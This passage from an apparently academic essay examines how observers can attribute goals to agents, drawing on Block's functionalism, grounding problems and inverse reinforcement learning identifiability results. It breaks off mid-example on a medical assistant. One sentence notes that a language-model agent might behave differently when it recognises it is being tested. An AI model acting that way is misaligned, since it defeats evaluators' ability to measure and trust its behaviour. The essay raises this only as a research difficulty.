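To prove this, Ketland pairs the things in the model with the things in the world and copies the relations across, as with the teapot. He also found a small error in the earlier claim, because a theory's observable consequences can all be true even though no model of the theory matches the observable facts. His example is a formal theory of truth for arithmetic, which implies nothing false about numbers but cannot be true of the ordinary numbers. He suggests that a real case would depend on whether there are infinitely many observable things, so an observer with a finite log can presumably ignore the exception.

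Therefore, if any set of inner states counts as a property, an observer who says only that *some* inner state fills the role of wanting the rod adds almost nothing to the log. The claim is hardly stronger than saying that the agent behaved as if it wanted the rod, and it doesn't explain why the agent fetched it.

Functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles, would reply that W has to *cause* the fetching. This helps only if "cause" means more than "whatever relation has the right structure". Newman made the same point about the causal relation Russell had in mind for physics, which Newman took to be "causal continuity". If we know directly what it is for two events to be causally adjacent, then Russell's claim has real content, but we know something besides structure. Newman thought Russell had to accept this, though it creates difficulties. We presumably learn about causal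 proximity from pairs of our own perceptions, and would have to extend the idea to cover atoms. Once we allow that we know one such relation directly, it is also hard to say why we couldn't know others. Demopoulos and Friedman complain that Russell never explained how anyone gets this knowledge.

Someone watching an agent has to concede less, because Lewis's method already includes "because" among the words that people understand beforehand. Being in h₁, h₂ or h₄ is then not enough, since putting the agent into one of those states would also have to cause the fetching. The teapot fails too, since it has no effect on the coin. But the right causal relations can also occur in things that nobody would ordinarily say had goals.

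### The drinks machine and the economy

Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) introduces functional descriptions with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. The machine has two internal states, S1 and S2. In S1, a nickel (five cents) produces nothing and moves the machine to S2, while a dime (ten cents) produces a Coke and leaves it in S1. In S2, a nickel produces a Coke, a dime produces a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin returns the machine to S1. The description specifies nothing else about S1 and S2, so they could be positions of a lever or charges in a circuit. A very crude functionalist might call S1 the desire for a dime and S2 the desire for a nickel. Nobody believes that a drinks machine desires anything, but functionalists make the same sort of claim about a much larger description of a person.

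The words "nickel", "dime" and "Coke" keep their ordinary meanings in this description. In Block's phrase, they "tack down" the internal states at the edges. Suppose we remove them and write "input 1", "input 2", "output 1" and "output 2" instead. The rules stay the same, and many more things can now follow them:

| In the description | Drinks machine | National economy |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | It holds no money | The interest rate is 4 per cent |
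| State 2 | It holds five cents | The interest rate is 6 per cent |
| Input 1 | A nickel | A foreign loan arrives |
| Input 2 | A dime | Export revenue arrives |
| Output 1 | A Coke | The treasury pays a dividend |
| Output 2 | A nickel in change | The treasury repays a lender |

A government could arrange this quite easily. When a loan arrives while the rate is 4 per cent, the government pays nothing and raises the rate to 6. When another loan arrives, it pays the dividend and lowers the rate back to 4. The economy then satisfies the numbered description just as well as the drinks machine does, and the causal relations are real.

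Block imagines the same thing on the scale of a mind. A wealthy sheik gains control of a small country's economy, such as Bolivia's, and manipulates it until it is functionally equivalent to himself. Each of his mental states, inputs and outputs has an economic counterpart with the same causes and effects. The counterparts needn't be natural quantities. He could use the fifth time derivative of the balance of payments if he could make it behave in the right way. If a mind is whatever satisfies the numbered description, Bolivia's economy now has one. Block takes it as given that no economy could have mental states, however much "powerful hobbyists" distort it.

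That is an appeal to intuition, and a determined functionalist could reject it. But the economy raises another problem, which doesn't depend on whether it has a mind. When the sheik is thirsty, the economy is in the state that corresponds to his desire for water. There is nothing about water in the numbered description, and the state itself may be a trade deficit that leads to a change in the tax rate. Someone who accepts that this state is a desire still has to explain what makes it a desire for *water*.

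To exclude the economy, one could go back to describing the inputs and outputs physically. Block argues that the theory would then stop being *liberal* (attributing minds to things that have none) but become *chauvinist* (denying minds to things that have them). If outputs are movements of arms and legs, the theory leaves out intelligent creatures shaped like snakes, and others that might communicate by emitting strong magnetic fields. If inputs and outputs are nerve impulses, it leaves out all machines. Listing a separate physical description for each species wouldn't tell us what the species have in common, and would omit creatures that might have existed but don't.

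Block also imagines a person so badly burned that the best way to communicate is by changing the brain's electrical activity, thinking exciting thoughts for dots and dull ones for dashes. The brain is then part of the output device. Functionalists hold that mental states can have endlessly many physical forms, so they should say the same about inputs and outputs. Describing outputs as actions, such as "punching the offending person", would abandon the attempt to define the mind in non-mental terms. Block thinks functionalists have to produce a suitable vocabulary for inputs and outputs, though he doesn't claim to have proved that none exists.

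### Swapping the exit and the wall

A similar substitution makes trouble for the agent in the grid world. Suppose there are two agents. The *leaver* looks for an exit, steps through it and stays outside. If it comes to a wall, it turns away. The *presser* looks for a wall, presses itself against the bricks and stays there, and turns away from exits. Stepping through does nothing at a wall, pressing does nothing at an exit, and an agent that is outside or against the bricks can only stay there or turn back. The observer records both agents' runs using numbers alone:

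| Numbered record | The leaver | The presser |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 leads to action 1 | At an exit, it steps through | At a wall, it presses against it |
| Action 1 leads to result 1 | It is outside | It is against the bricks |
| Input 2 leads to action 2 | At a wall, it turns away | At an exit, it turns away |

Let s be the operation that swaps "exit" with "wall", "steps through" with "presses against", and "outside" with "against the bricks". If e is a room, s(e) is the same room with its exits and walls exchanged. If π is the leaver's policy, s(π) is the presser's. Start the leaver in e and the presser in s(e). They face swapped things, so they take swapped actions. These have swapped results, so the agents face swapped things again at the next step. This continues for as long as the runs last, so the two courses of events differ only by the swap:

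> h(s(π), s(e)) = s(h(π, e))

The map s exchanges exits and walls, and applying it twice gives back the original room, so it pairs every possible room with another one or with itself. A complete record of the leaver in every room therefore contains exactly the same numbered runs as a complete record of the presser. Nobody could tell from the numbers which agent is trying to get out and which is trying to stand against a wall.

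An observer with records from ordinary rooms might guess that the more common input was a wall, since such rooms have more wall than exit. But that guess would use a fact about rooms that isn't in the record. The clue disappears once the observer includes *every* room, because for each room with three walls and one exit there is a pavilion with three exits and one wall. More environments could help to tell a torpedo that pursues ships from one that pursues noise, but they can't help here, because the difficulty lies in what the words refer to.

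Philosophers have used permutations like this against several theories of meaning. Hilary Putnam's version, as Demopoulos and Friedman present it, pairs the objects in any consistent model of a theory with objects in the world and uses that pairing to determine what the theoretical words refer to. This makes the theory true, whatever it was meant to be about. Chalmers (2021), in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, notes that one can easily permute the contents of many mental representations without changing their roles in reasoning.

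The swap doesn't fool someone who watches the agents, because they can see which one is outside. It matters to an analyst who receives only a program's input and output codes, with no key to them, and to a philosopher who wants roles alone to determine what a goal is about. Both need something more to determine what the words refer to.

### What it takes to stop the swap

An observer can tell the leaver from the presser by fixing the meaning of a few words for sensors and effectors. If "input 1" means that a camera registers bricks, one run is enough. This raises Block's dilemma. An observer who wants to say that a wheeled robot and a program in a simulator share the goal of leaving needs words that cover both wheels and keyboard commands. But somebody who studies one system in many environments doesn't need a vocabulary for all possible minds, only knowledge of what this system's camera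 and motors do.

Fixing the meanings of the words for inputs and outputs doesn't settle what the inner states are. Block's toy example is a theory on which skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. It would be easy to build a machine with artificial skin, a movable brow, a recorded "ouch" and two internal states connected in this way, and he sees no reason to think that it would feel pain. Likewise, an observer who knows what the agent's camera and motors do can say which thing is the exit, but hasn't yet shown what the agent's inner states are.

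One could require more of the causal structure. Chalmers did this in reply to Putnam, who had argued in 1988 that every ordinary open system realizes every finite automaton, a machine with a finite table of states, like Block's. Shagrir recounts that John Searle similarly claimed the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. Suppose a rock passes through physical states p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ in four successive minutes, and an automaton goes through A, B, A, B. If we define A as "p₁ or p₃" and B as "p₂ or p₄", the rock has gone through the automaton's sequence.

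Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argues that Putnam's argument fails but shows the need for a better account of what it means for a physical system to implement an automaton. The rock has matched only one run of the automaton. To implement it, the rock would also have to make the right transitions reliably in all the runs that didn't happen. A drinks machine that had received two nickels would have responded differently to a dime, but the rock has no such response. Chalmers also prefers automata whose states have several components, so that the physical system must have a matching structure.

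These conditions exclude the rock. They don't exclude the economy, because Block's sheik arranges it so that all the conditionals are true, and he could in principle arrange its components too. They don't stop the swap either, because the numbered records of the leaver and the presser match in every possible room, and so match for what would have happened as well as for what did. Shagrir raises the further problem that one system might implement several automata at once.

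Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, objects to appealing to runs that never happened. He argues for a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a limited time every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a particular program on a particular input. He concludes that functional organisation can't explain feelings and visual experiences. Whatever its merits for conscious experience, the objection has less force for objectives. People attribute an objective partly to predict what a system will do in environments it hasn't encountered, so it matters what the rock would have done on other inputs.

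A different response is to restrict which properties count. Rudolf Carnap faced a version of Newman's problem in 1928, when he tried to define every scientific concept by structure alone. He proposed considering only *founded* relations, which correspond to something "experienceable" and "natural", and suggested treating foundedness as a basic concept of logic, which Demopoulos and Friedman find absurd. Lewis offered a related reply to Putnam in papers of 1983 and 1984, but as a claim about the world rather than about logic. He held that some properties mark real similarities between things, and that when our use of a word leaves several candidates for what it refers to, it refers to the most natural one.

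Counting only natural properties excludes the list of pairs that made a teapot into an agent, and the property of being h₁, h₂ or h₄. Ketland's proof requires every set to count as a property, so it fails if only natural ones count. The restriction probably also excludes an economy that relies on fifth derivatives. But it doesn't help with the leaver and the presser, because being a wall is as natural as being an exit, and pressing is as natural as stepping. We also have to say which properties are natural. Demopoulos and Friedman point out that we can't answer "the ones that appear in scientific laws" if those are the very properties we are trying to identify. A preference for natural properties could also mislead an observer whose agent pursues something odd, such as objects that are either yellow or round.

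Chalmers proposed a two-tier theory in 2021. The first tier contains basic concepts, whose content does not come from their role in reasoning. His candidates include "not", "number", "conscious", "space", "time", colours, "law", "in virtue of", "ought", "I" and "now". The second tier contains all other concepts, which get their content from the inferences that connect them with the basic ones. If "space" already refers to space, one can describe a wall as a region the agent cannot pass through and an exit as a gap between inside and outside. The swap then fails because the presser never gets past the wall.

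Chalmers admits that he is unsure how basic concepts get their content, and thinks it may be impossible to explain this in natural terms. He thinks an even more serious objection is that his theory needs a way to pick out the inferences that give a concept its content without already relying on that content. The first problem is harmless for an observer, because people who keep a log of a grid world already know what "inside" means. It matters more if the question is whether the *agent* has a concept of an exit.

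Theories of meaning as conceptual role were meant to answer questions of that kind. Block's survey distinguishes *short-arm* roles, which stop at the body's surface, from *long-arm* roles, which extend into the world. If the leaver has an internal symbol for exits, its short-arm role includes the camera signals that activate it and the motor commands it triggers. Its long-arm role also includes the real exits that cause those signals and that the leaver then walks through. Gilbert Harman defends a theory that uses only long-arm roles. Others combine a short-arm role with a second factor, such as a causal theory of reference, to connect the symbol with the world.

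Long-arm roles distinguish the leaver's symbol from the presser's, as long as the description of those roles uses "exit" with its ordinary meaning. If the description calls the exit only "thing 1", the swap works as before. Long-arm roles also raise the problem of error. If the leaver sometimes walks into a painting of an exit, then paintings are among the causes of its symbol, and we have to decide whether the leaver has misidentified the painting or its symbol means "exit or painting of one". Block, who gives the example of a person who mistakes coyotes for dogs, describes two proposals for settling such cases but doesn't claim that either has succeeded. One appeals to the person's dispositions to correct earlier answers, and the other to some idealisation that leaves errors out, as physicists ignore friction in the laws of free fall.

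### Symbols and vectors

Jerry Fodor complained that theories of conceptual role designed for computers confused words with what they stand for. On such a theory, he said, the meaning of "Napoleon won at Waterloo" would be like a set of instructions for finding that sentence in the New York Public Library. Following those instructions would lead only to more words, not to the man they refer to. Stevan Harnad's 1990 paper *The Symbol Grounding Problem* gave this difficulty its usual name. Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. The learner could look up entries forever without finding out what any of them meant. Harnad proposed that a system's elementary symbols should get their meaning from its ability to sort and identify objects through its senses, and that other symbols could be built from them.

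The learner's dictionary may well satisfy Lewis's conditions for defining words together, if each word has a unique place in the network, but it lacks the vocabulary that Lewis assumed the reader already understood. A language model trained only on text seems to be in much the same position, although it computes with vectors (long lists of numbers) rather than symbols with dictionary entries. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière named this problem in their 2023 paper *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They distinguish several meanings of grounding, including a link to the senses and movement, a place in a network of other representations, and reference to things in the world. They argue that reference is the central problem.

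Coelho Mollo and Millière think that for a model's internal states to refer to things, the model needs a causal connection with the world and a history of selection that gives those states the job of carrying information about particular things. They think a camera or a body is neither necessary for this nor enough. They argue that some language models can meet the condition, particularly those developers have adjusted using people's judgements of their answers. Those judgements depend partly on whether an answer is true, so the facts about exits can affect which internal states survive training, even if the model has never seen an exit.

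If they are right, text alone needn't leave a model in the position of Harnad's learner. But that would not show that any particular model has a goal about exits. An observer can say that a model is trying to reach the exit, and test the claim in many rooms, without knowing whether any of the model's vectors refers to exits. To say that the model reaches the exit *because* it represents the exit as its goal, the observer has to find the representation and show what it refers to.

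## Attribution by experiment, when the observer chooses the environments

An observer who uses ordinary words for the walls and exits of a grid world can build its rooms as well as watch an agent in them. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is a branch of machine learning that studies how to infer an objective from behaviour, and some of its results concern an observer who chooses the environments.

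In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer specifies a *reward*, the number of points each event is worth, and an algorithm searches for a policy that collects as many points as possible. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) instead started with a policy and the environment's dynamics (the probability that each action leads from one state to another) and looked for the rewards that the policy maximises.

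Later points count for less than earlier ones. If the *discount* is γ, a number between 0 and 1, a point that arrives t steps from now is worth γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, ten points are worth 9 if they arrive one step later and 8.1 if they arrive two steps later. The value of a policy is the total the agent can expect from it:

> r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher value from any state. This approach treats an objective as a reward that the agent maximises.

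### Points for entering the closet

If every state has zero reward, every policy has a value of zero and is therefore optimal, so zero reward fits any behaviour. More generally, a large set of rewards fits any one policy, a problem Ng and Russell called "degeneracy". They suggested choosing a reward that makes the agent's policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible. This is a sensible way to choose, but it gives no evidence that the agent has that reward.

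Excluding zero reward doesn't solve the problem. Take a floor plan with three places: a hall, a closet and the outside. The agent can walk between the hall and the closet, and can step outside from either. The run ends when it does. The observer sees that it always steps straight outside. Here are two rewards it might have:

| Move | Exit reward | Closet reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hall to outside | 10 | 10 |
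| Hall to closet | 0 | 18 |
| Closet to outside | 10 | −10 |
| Closet to hall | 0 | −20 |

Leaving directly from either room is the best policy under both the exit reward and the closet reward. An agent that starts in the hall gets 10 points by leaving directly and 9 by going through the closet, whether the reward is the exit reward (0 + 0.9 × 10) or the closet reward (18 + 0.9 × (−10)). If it starts in the closet, leaving directly beats going through the hall by 10 to 9 under the exit reward and by −10 to −11 under the closet reward. Yet an observer who settled on the closet reward would say that the agent likes entering the closet more than anything else.

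To construct the closet reward, give each place s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*. Here the closet has a potential of 20 and the other two places have 0. Then add to each move from s to s′ the amount

> F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole route, each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once in the discounted total, so it cancels. Only −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting place, remains. The totals for all routes from the same start change by the same amount, so their order stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that such additions never change the optimal policy, and that any other change to the reward, apart from a positive linear rescaling, may change it unless one assumes more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends this by describing all the transformations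 that preserve optimal policies.

The cancellation doesn't depend on where the walls are. If the observer bricks up the way out of the hall, the exit reward and the closet reward both favour going through the closet, and they favour the same behaviour in every other floor plan too. An observer who allows objectives to include points for particular moves can't remove this ambiguity by building more rooms, as long as the discount stays the same. But the closet reward makes stepping outside worth 10 points from the hall and −10 from the closet, so an observer who assumes that only *places* are worth points can exclude it immediately.

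### An observer who can rebuild the maze

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make that assumption. Their observer chooses an environment, sees what the agent does in it, and uses the result to choose another. They also assume the following:

- Every environment has the same set of d states.
- The agent has the same reward in all of them.
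- Its policy is optimal in each one.
- The observer knows the dynamics and, in the simplest version, sees what the agent would do from every state.

They use a test that Ng and Russell had proved. Write the reward as a list R with one number for each state. Let P_π contain the probabilities of moving between states under the policy π, and let P_a contain the probabilities under action a. Then π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

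> (P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The vector (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives each state's value to an agent that follows π from then on. The factor in front of it compares the states that π leads to next with those that a leads to. The condition means that the agent never gains by departing from π for one step. Each environment contributes a set of these inequalities, and the observer keeps only the rewards that satisfy all of them.

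Some ambiguities remain however many environments the observer tries. Adding the same number to every state's reward, or multiplying every state's reward by the same positive number, never changes what the agent does. The rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) express the same preferences in different units, which Amin and Singh compare to dollars and cents. They prove that two rewards produce the same behaviour in all environments only if they differ in this way. The observer also can't rule out a reward of zero in every state, because an agent with no preferences might happen to act like one that has them. Amin and Singh therefore require a method to find the right reward only when the agent has preferences.

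The observer can resolve other ambiguities by choosing a suitable environment. In one of their mazes, the agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also care a little about a square y that lies on some of the shortest paths. A maze with different walls shows that the agent values y. In another maze, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which gives the observer some idea of how much the agent values each.

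Their main theorem concerns an observer who can choose any dynamics at all, including jumps from one corner to another. Such an observer can find any reward that isn't constant to within ε on every state, once the points are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The number of environments needed grows only in proportion to log(d/ε). The procedure resembles a knockout tournament followed by a series of bets:

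1. Pair off the states. In each pair, let the agent stay where it is or jump to the other state, so that its choice shows which one it likes at least as much. One environment can hold all the pairs, and each round halves the number of candidates for the best state.
2. Find the worst state in the same way.
3. In each remaining state, let the agent either stay for good or take a bet that sends it to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. Raise or lower α, halving the range each time, until the agent is nearly indifferent. If this happens at α = 0.3, the state is worth about 0.7.

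For a hundred states and an accuracy of 0.01, this takes about twenty environments.

Amin and Singh think it unrealistic to assume an observer has so much control. They propose that an observer with a limited choice of environments always choose the one guaranteed to eliminate the most candidate rewards. They tested an approximate version of this rule in simulated mazes of 10 by 10 squares, where the observer could only add and remove walls. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, the estimate was wrong by more than 5 points on some square, even with the best combination of maze and settings. After 25 mazes chosen by their rule, the largest error averaged 0.27. With 25 mazes chosen at random, it was 0.97 at best, a level their rule had reached after 16 mazes.

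The simulated agents maximise their reward perfectly in every maze, as the theorem requires. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, describe the assumptions as full observability, optimal pursuit of the goal, perfect generalisation to new environments and an observer free to intervene. They consider these assumptions unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. An agent that behaves differently when it recognises a test would break the assumption that its reward stays the same. If an agent had false beliefs about the maze, the observer would misread its choices.

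### Agents that sometimes take the worse option

An agent that always takes its best option shows only which option it prefers. Many methods assume a noisier agent, which chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. If stepping outside is worth one point more than entering the closet, such an agent steps outside about 2.7 times as often. How often it chooses each option therefore shows how much more it values one than another.

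This still doesn't make a single environment enough. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every reward that produces a given policy π. Leaving out its dependence on time, it is

> r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

where E[v(s′)] is the average value of the state that action a leads to. The observer can choose any numbers v(s) as the values of the states, and the formula gives the one reward that fits them. These numbers do the same work as the potentials in the closet example, with the sign reversed. *Efficient Reward Identification* deals with rewards that can change over time, and picks among the candidates by preferring those that change rarely or that combine a small number of features. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that the ambiguity isn't a fault of any particular method. Two rewards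 that produce the same policy also produce the same data, so no amount of data from that environment can separate them.

Here, however, points belong to actions in states rather than to moves between states. The potential term depends on where an action leads, so changing the dynamics can expose it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that a noisy agent's behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines its reward up to a constant. An observer can write the formula once for each environment and, since the reward is the same, set the two right-hand sides equal. This gives an equation for each state-action pair, whose only unknowns are the two sets of values.

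The environments are sufficiently different if those equations have only one solution, apart from adding constants. Repainting the walls wouldn't help, because every action would still lead to the same place. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how a pair of environments can fail. If one potential in the first environment and another in the second change the reward in the same way, the original reward and the changed one both fit all the behaviour in both environments. Cao and colleagues also show that one environment is enough if the observer sees the agent act on the same reward under two different discounts. An experimenter might imitate a lower discount by ending runs at random, as long as the agent knows that runs can end this way.

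The same limits appear in more precise form in work from 2026. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the one-environment result to much more general sets of states and actions, and adds that the reward can be anything in situations the agent's policy never produces. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grid worlds that contain the same two kinds of squares in different layouts. Lessons in one layout leave strictly more candidate rewards than lessons in the other, and some of the extra candidates give wrong predictions when the layout changes. Recovering rewards can be harder with several agents. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that it may be impossible to recover a player's exact reward from one fixed pair of policies, or even to find a reward that leads to roughly the same best responses.

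An observer who only wants to predict the agent may not need to identify its reward fully. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, cites a 2022 proof that a reward learned in several environments will transfer to new ones if their transition matrices are linearly independent, even if the observer hasn't fully identified it. The observer can then correctly predict what the agent will do in an untried room without knowing exactly how many points each thing is worth.

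### Maximising a reward and minimising its opposite

Everything so far relies on the assumption that the agent optimises its reward either perfectly or with a certain kind of noise. But people's mistakes are often systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without this assumption. They define a *planner* p as whatever turns a reward R into a policy p(R), including all of the agent's skill, biases and blunders. The observer sees only the policy and has to work out both p and R.

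If we assume nothing about the agent's planner, any reward is compatible with its behaviour. Given a policy π and a reward R, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward it receives. Then p(R) = π. For example, an agent that walks into a wall all day may have the goal of being at the wall, or it may have the goal of leaving and a very poor planner.

This planner ignores its reward altogether, so one might hope to exclude it as a trick. The next example is harder to exclude. For any planner p, define its negative by

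> (−p)(R) = p(−R).

Applying −p to −R gives p(R), since the two minus signs cancel. If p maximises a reward, −p minimises it. In the hall, an agent that maximises the exit reward chooses 10 over 9, and an agent that minimises the negative of that reward chooses −10 over −9, so both step outside. If the observer moves the walls, every total for the second agent is still the negative of the total for the first, so the choice that gives the first agent its largest total gives the second its smallest. The two agents therefore act alike in every environment anyone could build, and no experiment can distinguish them.

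The difference between these two objectives may not matter to an observer who only wants to predict this agent, but it matters when somebody else acts on the attribution. A competent helper who believed that the agent wanted to be outside would open the door, while one who believed that it wanted to avoid being outside, and kept failing, would bolt the door. Armstrong and Mindermann consider machines that would infer people's preferences in order to serve them. They cite a proof that, whatever such a machine does, there is a reward for which it falls short of the best policy by at least half of the worst possible shortfall.

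### Why the simplest pair is no better

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Their argument goes as follows. Anyone who has a pair (p, R) can get the policy by applying p to R, which takes only a short extra program. So no pair that fits the policy can be much simpler than the policy itself. But three absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the policy, because a short program can build each of them from it:

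- a planner that always produces this policy, with zero reward;
- a planner that always takes the action worth the most points right now, with a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that always takes the action worth the fewest points right now, with the negative of that reward.

These pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit. For any sensible pair (p, R), the pair (−p, −R) is about as simple, since it only adds two minus signs.

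Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is *more* complex than the absurd ones, because it has to record exactly how irrational the person is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to include the sizes of these effects. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts as rational, and the same person may change their mind, so the policy alone doesn't determine which pair is reasonable. The conjecture may well be false for a simple agent in a grid world, where "take the shortest route outside" could be about the shortest description of the policy. Ranking pairs by simplicity would then put the sensible pair level with the absurd ones, not above them.

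One objection is that complexity depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that one could invent a language in which the right pair is "0". But somebody would have to know the right pair to choose that language, and the argument holds in any language where minus signs and basic operations are short to write. They also consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, and find that suitably written versions of the absurd pairs are still nearly as low in complexity as the policy. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward alone, doesn't help, because each absurd pair has one part that is trivial. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex doesn't help either, because one can meet that requirement by dividing the states into two groups and using a different absurd pair in each.

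A better objection is that people attribute goals to one another all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that don't come from observing behaviour, and call these *normative assumptions*. An example would be that agents usually do better than chance at getting what they want. This excludes the minimiser, but an observer has to assume it before the experiment. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts that a method must either assume how people's rewards lead to their behaviour or learn this from data, and chooses to learn it. It also cites work by Skalse and Abate on the dangers of assuming a model of behaviour. But supervised learning requires examples in which somebody already knows the reward, so the examples already contain normative assumptions.

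Looking inside the agent might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet at poker. She may want money and think that her cards will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, from his confident manner, that he will win. Her code could show which explanation is right if it computed her odds of winning from the cards and called when they were above a half. But this works only if the variable called "cards" stands for the cards, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this is the symbol grounding problem again.

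### What "square 37" has to mean

The mazes raise a similar problem. Amin and Singh number the states from 1 to d and use the same numbers in every environment. Square 37 remains square 37 when the observer changes the walls. Amin's later work with Jiang and Singh, about a machine that acts for a person in a series of tasks, also keeps one set of states throughout. These labels are the method's *anchor*, which is what the observer takes as already fixed so that behaviour in one environment can count for or against a claim about another. Nobody has a single list of states for a language model that solves a maze and later answers e-mail.

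Labelling states by object or place doesn't always work. Suppose an agent picks up whatever opens the door and then stands still. It takes the yellow rod in rooms where the rod works and the blue ball in rooms where the ball works. If the states are "holding the rod" and "holding the ball", some rooms show that the rod is worth at least as much as the ball and others show the reverse. The two must then be worth the same, which gives no reason to expect the agent to pick the one that works. If the states are "holding a key" and "holding something else", a higher reward for holding a key explains the agent's choice in every room and predicts its choice in the next.

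But defining labels by their roles rules out some experiments. Amin and Singh's theorem requires an observer who can combine the states with any dynamics. Suppose "exit" means whatever the agent can reach once a door is open. To find out whether the agent wants to be outside or wants to go through doors, the observer could knock a hole in the wall and see whether the agent still leaves. By this definition, a room with a hole and no door has no exit, so the agent's behaviour there can't show how much it values exits. The observer needs the word "outside", with its ordinary meaning, to describe the result.

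Some role labels make experiments useless, as "target" did for the torpedo. Suppose the states are labelled only with numbers, and each is defined only by how the states lead to one another. The observer can then carry out Amin and Singh's whole procedure on both the leaver, which wants to be outside, and the presser, which wants to be against the bricks. The procedure will give the same answer for both, that the agent wants state 1, and that answer will be correct to within ε.

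## Attribution when beliefs are unknown, tested on a medical assistant

The observer of the mazes knew how each maze worked, assumed that the agent knew it too, and tried to find out what the agent wanted. Since behaviour depends on both beliefs and desires, one can instead assume that the observer knows what the agent wants and try to infer its beliefs from its behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) did this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* for AI systems that act on a *world model*, an internal and possibly implicit account of what their actions will cause. They asked how well an observer who has watched such a system in one environment can predict what it will do in another.

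The example is a medical assistant that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Its utility Y is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not, and it picks the treatment with the higher expected utility according to its world model. Blood pressure Z, which is either high (Z = 1) or low (Z = 0), also influences the disease.

Bellot and colleagues describe both the hospital and the assistant's world model as *structural causal models*. Such a model has a rule for each variable that computes the variable's value from other variables and from hidden factors, such as the patient's fitness. An *intervention* replaces one variable's rule and leaves the others unchanged. If a second drug keeps everyone's blood pressure high, the rule for Z becomes "Z = 1". Patients on this drug may respond differently from patients whose blood pressure was already high, because the hidden factors that raised the latter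 group's pressure may also affect how well a treatment works.

Bellot and colleagues call a system *grounded* in an environment if its beliefs about the effects of each decision match what happens there. A grounded assistant knows, for example, how often treatment 1 leads to recovery in the hospital where it learned. Philosophers use "grounding" differently, for what makes the assistant's variable Z stand for blood pressure at all. Bellot and colleagues take that for granted when they use the same variables for the assistant's world model and the observer's records. They assume that the assistant's beliefs match those records, which they consider reasonable if, for instance, the assistant learned by reinforcement learning in the same hospital.

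### Five kinds of patient

Suppose there are five equally common kinds of patient, and nobody can tell which kind a patient is. The table gives the treatments that work for each kind, first in the training hospital and then with the second drug, according to two possible world models:

| Kind of patient | Usual blood pressure | In training | With the drug, model A | With the drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
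| 1 | High | Only 1 | Only 1 | Only 1 |
| 2 | Low | Only 1 | Neither | Only 0 |
| 3 | Low | Only 0 | Only 1 | Only 0 |
| 4 | High | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Low | Neither | Only 1 | Only 0 |
| **Expected utility of treatment 0** | | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| **Expected utility of treatment 1** | | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

In training, a grounded assistant prescribes treatment 1, which cures three in five patients, rather than treatment 0, which cures two in five. The observer needs records of both treatments, perhaps from a period when the assistant was still experimenting. Models A and B fit these records equally well. But once the second drug has raised everyone's blood pressure, an assistant with model A prescribes treatment 1 and an assistant with model B prescribes treatment 0, even though both have the objective of helping as many patients as possible recover.

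The models agree about patients of kinds 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was high anyway. They disagree about the other three kinds, but the training hospital never had a patient of those kinds with high blood pressure, so more patients from the same hospital wouldn't help the observer choose between the models.

### When an observer can rule out a treatment

The *preference gap* of treatment 1 over treatment 0 is the expected utility of 1 minus that of 0, according to the assistant's world model. With the drug, it is 0.6 under model A and −0.4 under model B. To find the whole range, we separate what the records determine from what they don't. The two kinds of patient with high blood pressure contribute 0.4 to the expected utility of treatment 1, which cures both, and 0.2 to that of treatment 0, which cures one. The other three kinds together can contribute anything from 0 to 0.6 to the expected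 utility of either treatment. So the expected utility of treatment 1 is between 0.4 and 1, and that of treatment 0 is between 0.2 and 0.8.

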